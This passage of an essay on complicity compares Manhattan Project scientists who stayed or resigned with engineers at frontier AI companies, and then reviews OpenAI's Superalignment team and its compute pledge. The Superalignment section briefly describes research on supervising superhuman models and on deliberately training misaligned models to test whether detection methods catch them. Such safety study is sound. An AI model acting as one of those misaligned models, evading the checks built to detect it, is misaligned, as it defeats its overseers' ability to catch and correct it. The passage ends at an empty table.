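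*Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. His departure probably had no effect on the bomb. Braun and colleagues' book describes him as frustrated that the laboratory made so little use of his talents, so it could easily spare him. His colleagues did not know why he had left, so they could not follow his example.

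### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. The most common reason they gave was curiosity: they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others had come to believe that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and they put off their objections until peacetime. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

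Waiting for the test was a poor way to influence how the bomb was used, because the United States bombed Hiroshima just three weeks after the test on 16 July 1945. The argument about Japan was more serious, because people were still dying in the Pacific war and a bomb that ended it might save more lives than it took. Someone who believed this had a new reason to stay, whether or not it was a good one.

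Rotblat's account of his colleagues may be unfair to some of them. He based it on conversations before he resigned and others much later, because he could not discuss the matter in between. Some colleagues may also not have known that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote in June 1945 that they had feared German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. By silencing Rotblat, the security officers may have kept from his colleagues the fact most likely to change their minds.

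### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The Chicago scientists worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory, which had developed the first nuclear reactor. They had largely solved their main problems by then, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that they had more time and distance for second thoughts than people at the other sites. On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton briefed them on the discussions of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics* says the briefing set off a flurry of activity at the laboratory. Nine days later a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck, produced what became known as the Franck Report. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard.

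*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) urged the government not to make an unannounced atomic attack on Japan. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

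Their main argument was about what would follow the war. The basic physics was common knowledge, so secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, and other countries might overcome its lead in three or four. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, perhaps by rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to win the trust that an agreement required. If the government thought an agreement unlikely, the committee argued, it had reason to delay even a demonstration, because any display of the bomb would start the race.

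Four physicists on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel rejected the proposal: Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). The government therefore had the support of some of the project's most eminent scientists when it overruled the others.

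Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped start the American project by drafting a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, kept trying to restrain the bomb's use. On 17 July 1945, the day after the test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) said that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed, and that a country which set the precedent of using such weapons might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Szilard's first draft had opposed any use of the bomb in the war. The signers included the physicist Eugene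 Wigner and an assistant director of the laboratory, as well as many research assistants and junior chemists.

Truman never saw the petition. Groves insisted that it go through official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August before sending it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, where an assistant filed it as secret. At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, many people were willing to sign, but the military stopped the petition there, saying it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, the physicist Edward Teller meant to collect signatures until Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business exerting political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

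The secrecy rules also kept many workers from knowing that they were building a bomb, so relatively few people could have signed. The petition could reach the president only through Groves, the man most determined to stop it. A deeper weakness was that most of the scientists feared Germany and wanted the project to succeed while it still depended heavily on their work. By the time that fear had gone, the bomb was nearly finished and they had little left to withhold.

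Rotblat resigned at the one time scientists as a group might have had both a reason to stop and some power to delay the bomb. A joint resignation that winter would have been a much stronger threat than a petition in July. Nobody knows whether it would have worked, and people still disagree about whether a delay would have saved lives or prolonged the war.

Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition, infers that officials used lists of the signers to retaliate against them. The official lists he found sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when they left the project. Most of the signers did not go on working in the weapons industry, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they did not want to. Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard but found none.

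### What they achieved after the war

The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the Franck Report. Chicago's atomic scientists were then campaigning for the McMahon bill, which would put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and against the May-Johnson bill, which gave the military a larger role. Wellerstein (2012) shows in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that the officer who forwarded the request believed the scientists wanted to prove they had recognised the political dangers before the bombings. The censors removed several passages with no technical content. They had already blacked out a sentence in the original which, as far as Wellerstein can make out, warned that other nations might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

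Congress passed the McMahon bill that summer. The scientists were only one influence on the vote, and civilian control did not prevent the arms race they had predicted. The new commission oversaw the production of thousands of weapons. Still, the scientists' warning, which had failed in 1945, was useful a year later as evidence of their judgement. They had that evidence only because they had written the warning down in time.

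Rotblat gave up weapons research for medical physics. In 1946 he helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association, whose travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, the Atom Train, drew 150,000 visitors on its first tour. His campaigning brought him together with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and from 1957 he was a central figure in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Braun and colleagues write that Pugwash contributed substantially to treaties that helped prevent nuclear war. These writers are Rotblat's friends and colleagues, and the influence of the conferences is hard to separate from everything else that shaped the treaties. But Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, so others also thought the contribution was real.

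Scientists who stayed had this later influence too. Chadwick, Rabinowitch and Szilard all stayed, and Chadwick sat on the Atomic Scientists Association's executive committee beside Rotblat. People listened to all of them because they had worked on the bomb. But much of what these scientists did after 1945 was an attempt to contain a danger they had helped to create, and only the work that went beyond repairing the damage could count in favour of having joined. The same limit applies to anyone who may be tempted to join a dangerous project now in order to be a credible critic later.

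### Degrees of complicity

Tens of thousands of people worked on the atomic bomb, and most of them could say that it would have fallen on Hiroshima without them. But the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for what the group does, whatever difference she makes. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that nobody should accuse one of these airmen of homicide, but that he still has a lasting moral connection to the dead. He owes them at least regret and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace.

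Kutz also describes a pacifist named Miriam, whose university laboratory does research for the US Defense Department that will probably go into weapons. She tells herself that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her daily work makes no sense apart from the larger project, so she cannot sincerely see herself as outside it. Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the institution she serves.

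Kutz's principle explains why a replaceable person can still be accountable, but it doesn't say how much blame she deserves. Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to grade it. Unlike Kutz, they require some causal connection. In their view, a complicit person contributes, or might contribute, to a wrong that somebody else commits. People whose actions are part of the wrong itself are joint wrongdoers, which is usually worse. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make blame depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for helping, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as

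*blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

Responsibility requires that a contributor act voluntarily and that she know, or should have known, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. If any of these conditions fails completely, she bears no responsibility and no blame. A bank clerk who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. A contributor who rejects the wrongdoer's purpose avoids only the second part of the sum, the blame for sharing that purpose, and can still be blamed for contributing.

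The size of a contribution depends partly on how essential it is. It may be necessary however events unfold, or it may matter only in some cases, like that of a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. A contribution also counts for more if it is causally close to the wrong, if the contributor cannot reverse it, or if she helped make the plan. These factors have no common unit, so the formula is better for comparing two people in the same project than for calculating a score.

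Complicity in this sense can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the militias responsible controlled refugee camps in neighbouring countries and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies knew the militias were diverting their supplies. Lepora and Goodin consider the agencies complicit, but think it was right to provide medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. The agencies should have refused to take part where the aid did more to strengthen the militias than to help the refugees.

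In early 1944 Rotblat was working voluntarily and knew he was helping to make a weapon. He did not share the aim of using it, and at first he had little reason to think anyone would use it except in response to a German bomb. Groves's remark in March gave him more reason for suspicion. His contribution at Los Alamos was probably small and easy to replace, though his earlier experiments in Liverpool, which helped establish that a bomb was feasible, may have mattered more. But he hoped to protect millions of people from a Nazi bomb, and if that threat had been real, it could have justified considerable complicity.

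By December the threat had gone. Another month of Rotblat's work at Los Alamos would have contributed about as much to the bomb as the month before, but he could no longer claim that he was holding Hitler back. He also knew that Groves had other purposes for the bomb. Resigning ended his contribution, but he could not take back what he had shown in Liverpool. His later campaigning is close to what Levine thinks a participant in the Dresden raid would owe.

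Suppose a colleague had joined out of the same fear as Rotblat but stayed to see the test. By May 1945 he knew that Germany had surrendered. He kept contributing until much closer to the bombings than Rotblat did, and by August nobody could reverse his contribution. He stayed out of curiosity and did not wish to destroy a city, so he avoids the blame that comes from sharing the purpose, but he bears more of the remaining blame than Rotblat does. A colleague who thought the project should stop, and stayed only for his career, is harder to defend, because he had recognised the wrong and fear for a career is a much weaker excuse than being threatened with a gun.

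The colleague who stayed because of Japan did share the purpose. He is complicit only if the bombing was wrong, which he denied. That dispute can't be settled with Lepora and Goodin's formula, in which the badness of the act is a given. Franck and Szilard kept working for the project, so their protests did not cancel their contribution. But the protests showed that they did not share the plan to bomb without warning and were trying to prevent the wrong itself. By then their laboratory was also contributing less to the bomb than Los Alamos.

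### When the reason no longer holds

A person who takes a morally doubtful job because of some fact should notice when that fact changes, which is harder than it sounds. Rotblat had an unusually definite reason, and it still took him most of a year to act on his doubts. His colleagues' reasons for staying shifted from fear of Germany to curiosity about the test or hopes of ending the war with Japan, and they may hardly have noticed the change.

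*Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests writing down one's reasons for working on a project and the situations in which one would want to leave, ideally before starting. For Rotblat, "I will leave once I am certain there is no German bomb" would have been a poor condition, because he could not be certain until Chadwick happened to pass on the news. A better condition would have specified how unlikely a German bomb had to become, and when he would look at the question again.

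A new reason for staying may be a good one, and one test is whether it would have been enough to make the person join. A physicist who would have volunteered in 1943 to build an atomic bomb for use against Japan was consistent when he stayed, but one who would have refused that job had to explain why it was acceptable in 1945.

The case for working at a safety-minded AI company often resembles Rotblat's, since it assumes that someone more dangerous will otherwise build the technology first. Whether that is true depends on how close the rivals are, how careful they are, and whether the company is safer than they are. An employee can watch for changes in all of these, but she is unlikely to get news as clear as Rotblat's, because rival AI companies exist and are building powerful models. Her reason for staying will probably weaken gradually, for instance as her employer drops one safety commitment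 after another, so she needs to decide in advance how much weakening is too much.

The comparison is also limited because AI employees can usually speak more freely than Rotblat could. Under wartime secrecy law, he could have been arrested for explaining why he left. AI companies can impose confidentiality agreements, but their employees can usually resign in public or, as at Google, protest together against military contracts. Silence is therefore harder to excuse at an AI company than it was at Los Alamos, and a resignation has a better chance of persuading colleagues.

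The bomb was also a government project in a war that the United States had not started. A scientist could argue that the decision belonged to an elected president, and Szilard knew that the president was the person he had to persuade. Employees of a private company have less reason to defer to its executives on a risk to the public. They can also appeal to legislators, journalists and customers, although perhaps none of these groups could stop the company alone.

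In 1945, building the bomb and deciding to drop it were separate steps, and many of the scientists hoped to object between them. AI companies release new models every few months, so a failed objection to one model may still improve the next, a chance Franck and Szilard never had. But critics fear that a powerful model could cause a disaster without anyone deciding to use it for harm, perhaps during testing. A researcher who plans to help build such a model and argue about its use later may object too late.

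## Building AI models in order to do good later or elsewhere

An engineer thinks the race to build powerful AI is dangerous, and a frontier AI company offers her a job training its next model. She is inclined to accept because in a few years she would know how companies build such models and could move into safety work with some credibility. Or she could stay and donate much of her pay.

The engineer expects her daily work to increase the danger, whereas a researcher who tests models for deception hopes hers will reduce it. In the formula for a job's net value, everything the engineer can count under *G* comes from a later job or from what a charity does with her money. The harm also comes before the good, so if she never moves to safety work, or gives less than she meant to, she will have helped build the models and done little to offset the harm.

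### How capabilities work could do harm

Governments and researchers need time to learn how to control powerful AI and to make rules for it, and faster progress leaves them less. An expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of views on whether to take such jobs, gave an example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, and humanity would last only five years after inventing such AI. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before the invention to solve the other half. Each year that engineers bring the invention forward would then take away a year of work that nobody could make up. Other researchers think most useful safety work has to wait for stronger models, and if they are right, the loss is smaller.

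Progress at one company can also push its rivals to hurry, and its ideas reach them through publications and leaks. Exciting results attract investors and new companies. Another of the experts objected above all to engineers who publish their advances or make AI look profitable, and summed this up as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." But the effect on rivals may be partly offset because companies compete for the same chips, investors and staff, so an engineer who joins one company is not working for another.

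How much harm she does depends on the job. In its review of careers at frontier AI companies, last substantially revised in August 2024, 80,000 Hours gives its impression that progress is sped up most by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Better algorithms, model designs and data also contribute a lot. Scaling happens mainly in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining before he quit Anthropic. The review's first version, published in June 2023, warned specifically against making the training of very large models more efficient, unless the engineer feels "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

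The charity thought that fine-tuning a finished model or building products on top of it was less harmful, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and algorithms. But these jobs still bring in money that can pay for the next training run. The distinction is also weaker now. A month after the 2024 revision, OpenAI released o1, and much of that model's improvement in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Work on a finished model may therefore not be the less harmful choice for an engineer today.

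Most business and operations jobs speed up AI development indirectly, though an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may reduce risk. One expert called fundraising and publicity especially bad choices, because they can speed up a whole company while teaching little that is useful for safety work. The same expert suggested asking for a place on a safety team before settling for a pure capabilities job. The engineer should also watch for pressure away from safety work, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles.

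### One engineer among thousands, and a careful company in the lead

One expert thought that one more engineer hardly matters, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, and another person would add only 1/6,000 to that number. People who worry about AI are much scarcer, and the expert thought that one of them could do far more good by learning the field and gaining influence in it. Another expert replied that a few top researchers and engineers account for much of the progress. If so, a very talented person who chooses to work on safety instead of capabilities both slows capabilities and advances safety.

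They may each be right about different people. But the engineer's plan relies on her being good enough to matter later, and someone that good probably contributes more than average to capabilities in the meantime. She cannot consistently assume that she is ordinary now and will be exceptional in five years, unless she expects the job to make her exceptional.

The small-share argument is also weaker for anyone who advises many engineers at once. The expert who made the argument excluded large companies and funders from it, and a career charity with a wide readership is in a similar position. A commenter on the 2023 review asked 80,000 Hours whether sending people to several competing companies makes sense if the aim is for the whole field to move slowly.

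80,000 Hours argues that helping a frontier company can be justified because a careful company in the lead might lower the risk. Such a company could study dangerous models before reckless rivals have them, use its own models to improve security, and give governments credible warnings. It could also set an example. The charity believes that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", which tied safety measures to what its models could do, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But a company must stay near the front to do all this, and competition pushes it towards behaving like its rivals. At best, the argument justifies working only for a company that is clearly more careful than the ones it keeps behind.

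Slowing down might also backfire. If computing power keeps growing while AI companies hold back from using it, a company that later resumes could make a sudden jump in capability, and researchers would have little time to study the models in between. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. The argument assumes that chipmakers would keep expanding at nearly the same pace even if AI progress slowed, which is doubtful because AI companies are such important customers.

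Another commenter compared the question to whether one should work at a leading oil company. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, answered that emitting greenhouse gases is broadly harmful, whereas it is unclear whether advancing AI is, and that a careful AI project might greatly reduce the chance of extinction. The commenter replied that the companies should first show that they can control what they are building. Much of the disagreement about capabilities jobs is about whether they can, because if nobody knows how to make very powerful AI safe, a careful company in the lead only reaches the dangerous point first.

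### A test for harmful jobs

80,000 Hours gives five reasons for its general advice against seriously harmful careers. The work may violate people's rights, people may overestimate its benefits, they may be wrong about ethics, the work can have hidden harms such as a damaged reputation or worse habits, and harmless jobs are often nearly as good. The last reason counts strongly against the engineer's plan. She could learn machine learning at a company that applies existing models, for instance in medicine, without advancing the most powerful ones, though she would learn less about the frontier there.

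The charity allows exceptions when the benefits are at least roughly 100 times the harms, though this threshold could range from 10 to 1,000 times depending on a person's ethics. The engineer should count only benefits that would not have happened anyway, and she should be highly confident in the estimate. Below the threshold, the charity asks about means, consent, exploitation and justice, and one bad answer is usually enough reason to refuse. If the harm is only a side effect and otherwise unobjectionable, benefits 2 to 5 times as large may be enough.

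The question about means is hard to answer for the engineer. Faster progress is arguably a side effect of her plan, since she would learn and earn as much if her model were no better than the last one. But the company hires her to make it better, so she has to aim every day at what she considers dangerous. The people at risk have not agreed to the danger. The arrangement also looks unjust, because the profits go to staff and investors while the danger falls on everybody. On a strict reading of the procedure, she should refuse unless the benefits are enormous.

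80,000 Hours did not read its own test so strictly. In 2023 it said it was "really unclear" how capabilities jobs fit the test, partly because many ethical views treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. It guessed that recommending such jobs was sometimes right, but added that it could easily change its mind. Yet the charity lists weapons development among the jobs whose harms are probably too great. AI could be different because a frontier company might prevent the catastrophe, so the engineer needs to believe that her own employer might do so before she relies on the exception.

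### The test applied to finance

To show how the test works, 80,000 Hours imagined someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 of it to effective charities. Its unit is the value of giving $1 to a random American. A dollar to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households, is worth at least 20 units, a deliberately low figure given that the recipients are about 100 times poorer than Americans. The charity judged the Against Malaria Foundation about four times as effective again, so a dollar there is worth 80 units. The year's donation comes to

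*50,000 × 80 = 4,000,000 units*

which is as good as handing $4 million to random Americans, and enough to save about seven lives.

The charity found a rough estimate that finance workers cost the American economy about 30% of their salaries, which it put at about $70,000 a year in this case. Its own estimate of the harm from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely was $42,000. At the higher figure, the donation does about 57 times as much good as the job does harm. If one job did both kinds of harm in full, the ratio would be about 36.

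Neither ratio reaches 100, so the details of the job matter. A banker who sells people mortgages while hiding the risk is deceiving them, and no donation is likely to make that acceptable. A hedge-fund trader who profits at the expense of other investors is more like a poker player, because those investors understand the risk and have chosen to take it.

The figures are rough, but the benefits would still be 5 times the harm even if the harm were about 11 times greater than estimated. It is also implausible that an average finance job does as much harm as the donation does good, because the sector would then be doing harm on the scale of killing tens of millions of people a year.

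### Why the same estimate is much harder for AI

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the engineer speeds up the field by 1/6,000, so that a year of her work brings powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half, and that each month of lost preparation raises the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Her year of work would then add about two in a million to that chance, or roughly 16,000 expected deaths among eight billion people. By comparison, a $50,000 donation saves seven lives.

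If the effect of a lost month is 10,000 times smaller, her work causes between one and two expected deaths, and the donation does about four times as much good as the job does harm. If her company is the careful leader that lowers the risk, her work may save thousands of people even if she donates nothing. Accounting for the fact that someone else might otherwise do her job would reduce the harm, but probably by much less than a factor of 10,000. The result depends almost entirely on the effect of a lost month, which nobody knows how to measure.

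If she gave the money to AI safety organisations instead of malaria charities, the benefits might be as large as the harms. But both would then be guesses, and she would struggle to show with high confidence that the benefits are 100 times larger, or even 5 times larger. An honest estimate might still favour taking the job if she thinks progress at her company is harmless or helpful, but it would give little support to an engineer who believes the race she is joining is dangerous.

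### How the experts divided

For its collection of anonymous advice, 80,000 Hours approached the 22 people it thought best informed, knowing that their views varied, and 11 replied. By a rough count, five were open to some capabilities jobs for the skills, influence or better relations between companies they could bring. Four opposed such work or told readers to be sceptical of it by default, and the other two said the answer depends mostly on the research itself. The charity thinks the replies reasonably represent the range of views, but we can't tell how common each view is from a small group picked for its disagreements.

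Most of the five experts who were open to capabilities work attached conditions. One favoured junior jobs for learning if the person keeps friends who worry about AI and keeps reading about the risks, and opposed them otherwise. In senior jobs, this expert wanted the person to press the company to work on the risks. Another would accept capabilities work from someone who makes large AI companies trust one another more, so that they can agree on safety rules. This expert thought that lowering one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it by 1% would be enough, but that 0.1% might be too little. A new engineer probably could not measure such a change, and the expert advised people who cannot judge such things to stay out of capabilities research.

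One of the two experts who focused on the research was stricter than some of the others about learning on the job. This expert advised against working on the main obstacles to human-level AI, such as the cost of training large models, unless the work clearly helps safety or comes with careful safeguards. Gaining skills would not be a good enough reason to do it, though student projects rarely matter much either way. The engineer has been offered a job training a frontier company's next model, which is clearly work this expert would avoid.

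The charity's own advice became more cautious. In 2023, 80,000 Hours considered broad progress in capabilities probably harmful but thought that many of the jobs, especially junior ones, were harmless or even useful. It later explained that it had decided in May 2024 to revise the review because events of the previous year had made it more concerned. The revision calls it a "pretty reasonable" rule of thumb to avoid work whose primary effect is to accelerate progress, but allows exceptions. As of September 2026, the charity had added some later events but still gave August 2024 as the date of its last substantial update, so its judgements of particular companies are too old for an engineer to rely on.

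### Learning now, helping later

A commenter described a common plan, in which an engineer builds technical skills at a top AI company and pushes for safe decisions on the side. 80,000 Hours replied that this was reasonable for many people in many roles, but was more sceptical about pushing for safe decisions. The skills are probably the best part of the plan. 80,000 Hours thinks frontier companies are among the best places in the world to learn about AI, and that what people learn and whom they meet early in a career can matter more than the direct effects of a junior job.

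The charity is nonetheless wary of the argument that a slightly harmful job is acceptable because of the good it will make possible, since people can use it to justify nearly anything. The engineer might also change her mind about the danger for bad reasons. One expert would not be surprised if somebody joined OpenAI or DeepMind for the skills, made friends there, came to admire the models, and ended up believing that the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another warned that the engineer might keep getting promoted in a comfortable job and never start working on safety.

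Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire her because they have to judge the company she worked for, especially if she still owns part of it.

Her plan also depends on how soon she expects dangerous AI. If she expects it within a few years, she may finish learning too late to use what she has learned, and her work brings the date closer. Several decades would give her time to make up for the harm, but also to learn more slowly somewhere else. The plan makes most sense for someone early in her career who would stay briefly in a job that teaches a skill safety teams need and she cannot learn elsewhere. She would do well to set a leaving date before she starts and to keep the six to twelve months of savings that the charity recommends.

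### Giving away pay and shares

Donating appeals to engineers because frontier companies pay so well. Much of that pay is equity, though, and not every company has made it easy to give away. According to Field (2025), in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, OpenAI's staff grew frustrated after years without a chance to donate their shares, and the company did not open a donation round for current and former employees with eligible shares until November 2025.

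Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge, adding three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each share from newer staff, and that about half of all employees take part. She cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion at $95 a share. These totals imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate.

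*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the number of employees as 5,300. On that figure, the pledges average almost $9 million per participant, if current staff made all of them. An engineer who joins now should expect to give much less, because the early staff received their shares when the company was worth far less than the $1.5 trillion at which it went public in November 2026, and because she would get the lower matching rate. With the match, a $50,000 gift of shares would become $100,000, enough to save about 14 lives on the estimates used in the finance example. The match probably adds money that charities would not otherwise have received, since Anthropic's other shareholders bear its cost, which is the subject of Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

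She also has to subtract what the next candidate would give. In finance, few people donate a quarter of their income, so nearly the whole gift counts. At Anthropic, where half the staff take part in the programme, her replacement might well have pledged shares too. In that case, her contribution is whatever she gives beyond her replacement's pledge, plus any good she does by choosing better charities.

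Most of the pledged money has not reached anyone yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Shares may then sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement, so working charities could wait even longer. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of the public offering, but Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company itself has promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

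Donated shares also do not necessarily give charities a say in how the company behaves. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the documents for the public offering include irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charities.

An engineer who wants the AI race to slow down but plans to donate Anthropic shares would have conflicting interests, because her gift is worth more the faster Anthropic grows, and a slowdown might cost her charities money. A safety organisation that depends on such gifts would share the company's interest in a high share price, even though it may need to criticise the company. While she waits to donate, she also has a financial reason to think well of her employer. And she can earn money to give away by working in other industries. 80,000 Hours sometimes recommends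 quantitative trading for this purpose, which might fund many of the same donations without requiring her to build the models she fears.

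## OpenAI's Superalignment team: safety work and the legitimacy it lends

An engineer who plans to move from capabilities work to safety work needs a safety team that will take her. In July 2023 OpenAI seemed to offer an ideal one, though it dissolved the team ten months later. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) invited people who had succeeded in machine learning, but had never worked on safety, to "make the switch".

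Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They aimed to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI thought such AI might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and it admitted it had no way to stop a superintelligence from "going rogue". Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and they may be unable to do this when a model is far more capable than they are.

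The team planned to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the remaining safety work. Before trusting it, the team would need AI models that help people judge other models' work, and automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. As a final check, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them.

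### A fifth of the computing power

This research takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it. The words "to date" limited the pledge to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI also did not specify how it would spread that amount over the four years. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

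Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled it every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, alignment research would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20 units altogether, the share would be just over 1%. If OpenAI could provide most of the promised computing power in the last year, nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken the pledge.

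Whatever the pledge meant, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its budget never came close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused when it asked for more between budgets to start new projects. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, so the exact amount is unknown. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and the timeline *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes a TechCrunch report that managers often denied the team's requests for it.

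In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The researchers wanted to know whether the stronger model would just copy the weaker one's mistakes. It generally did better than the weaker model, though not as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. Researchers elsewhere could build on the method, which matters for *G*, the good a person does from within, because OpenAI had said that part of the team's job was to help make other companies' models safe. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

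The shortage gave anyone who had joined because of the pledge a reason to reconsider. It was also easier to notice than the news Rotblat waited for at Los Alamos, since a team member could compare the first quarterly budget with the promise. The hard part was deciding how many disappointing budgets to put up with, because someone who waits can always say that the big allocation is still to come, particularly when the company has never said when it is due.

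### Sutskever and Leike leave

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal, but after the staff rebelled he said he deeply regretted it. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever never came back to work and had no further part in running the Superalignment team, although according to some news reports he led it remotely.

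Most of these sources said the trouble over chips then got worse, because Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments about them. One disagreed, saying the trouble had existed from the start. If the majority are right, the team's access to computing power depended heavily on Sutskever's position in the company, and the team lost that protection in a dispute that had little to do with its research.

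Sutskever formally left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike said he was counting on the colleagues who remained to change the company's culture.

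Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. But they described a different kind of safety work, with more rigorous testing of models in development and less theorizing about how to control future ones. They wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". This is a reasonable research strategy, since theories about AI that nobody has built yet may turn out to be useless. But they did not explain why the team had been short of chips or what would happen to the rest of the pledge.

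OpenAI also said that it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them separate. Two weeks after the resignations, Holmes took this argument seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. A researcher who sits with the people training a model hears about problems early and can suggest changes before they become expensive, but her manager's success depends on finishing the model.

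### The later safety teams

Some of the team's work continued after the team ended. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that several members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. But *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people, had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. Kokotajlo did not think those who left had coordinated their departures, and said people were "individually giving up".

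OpenAI has since closed or rearranged several other teams concerned with safety or with its mission.

| Team | Its work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
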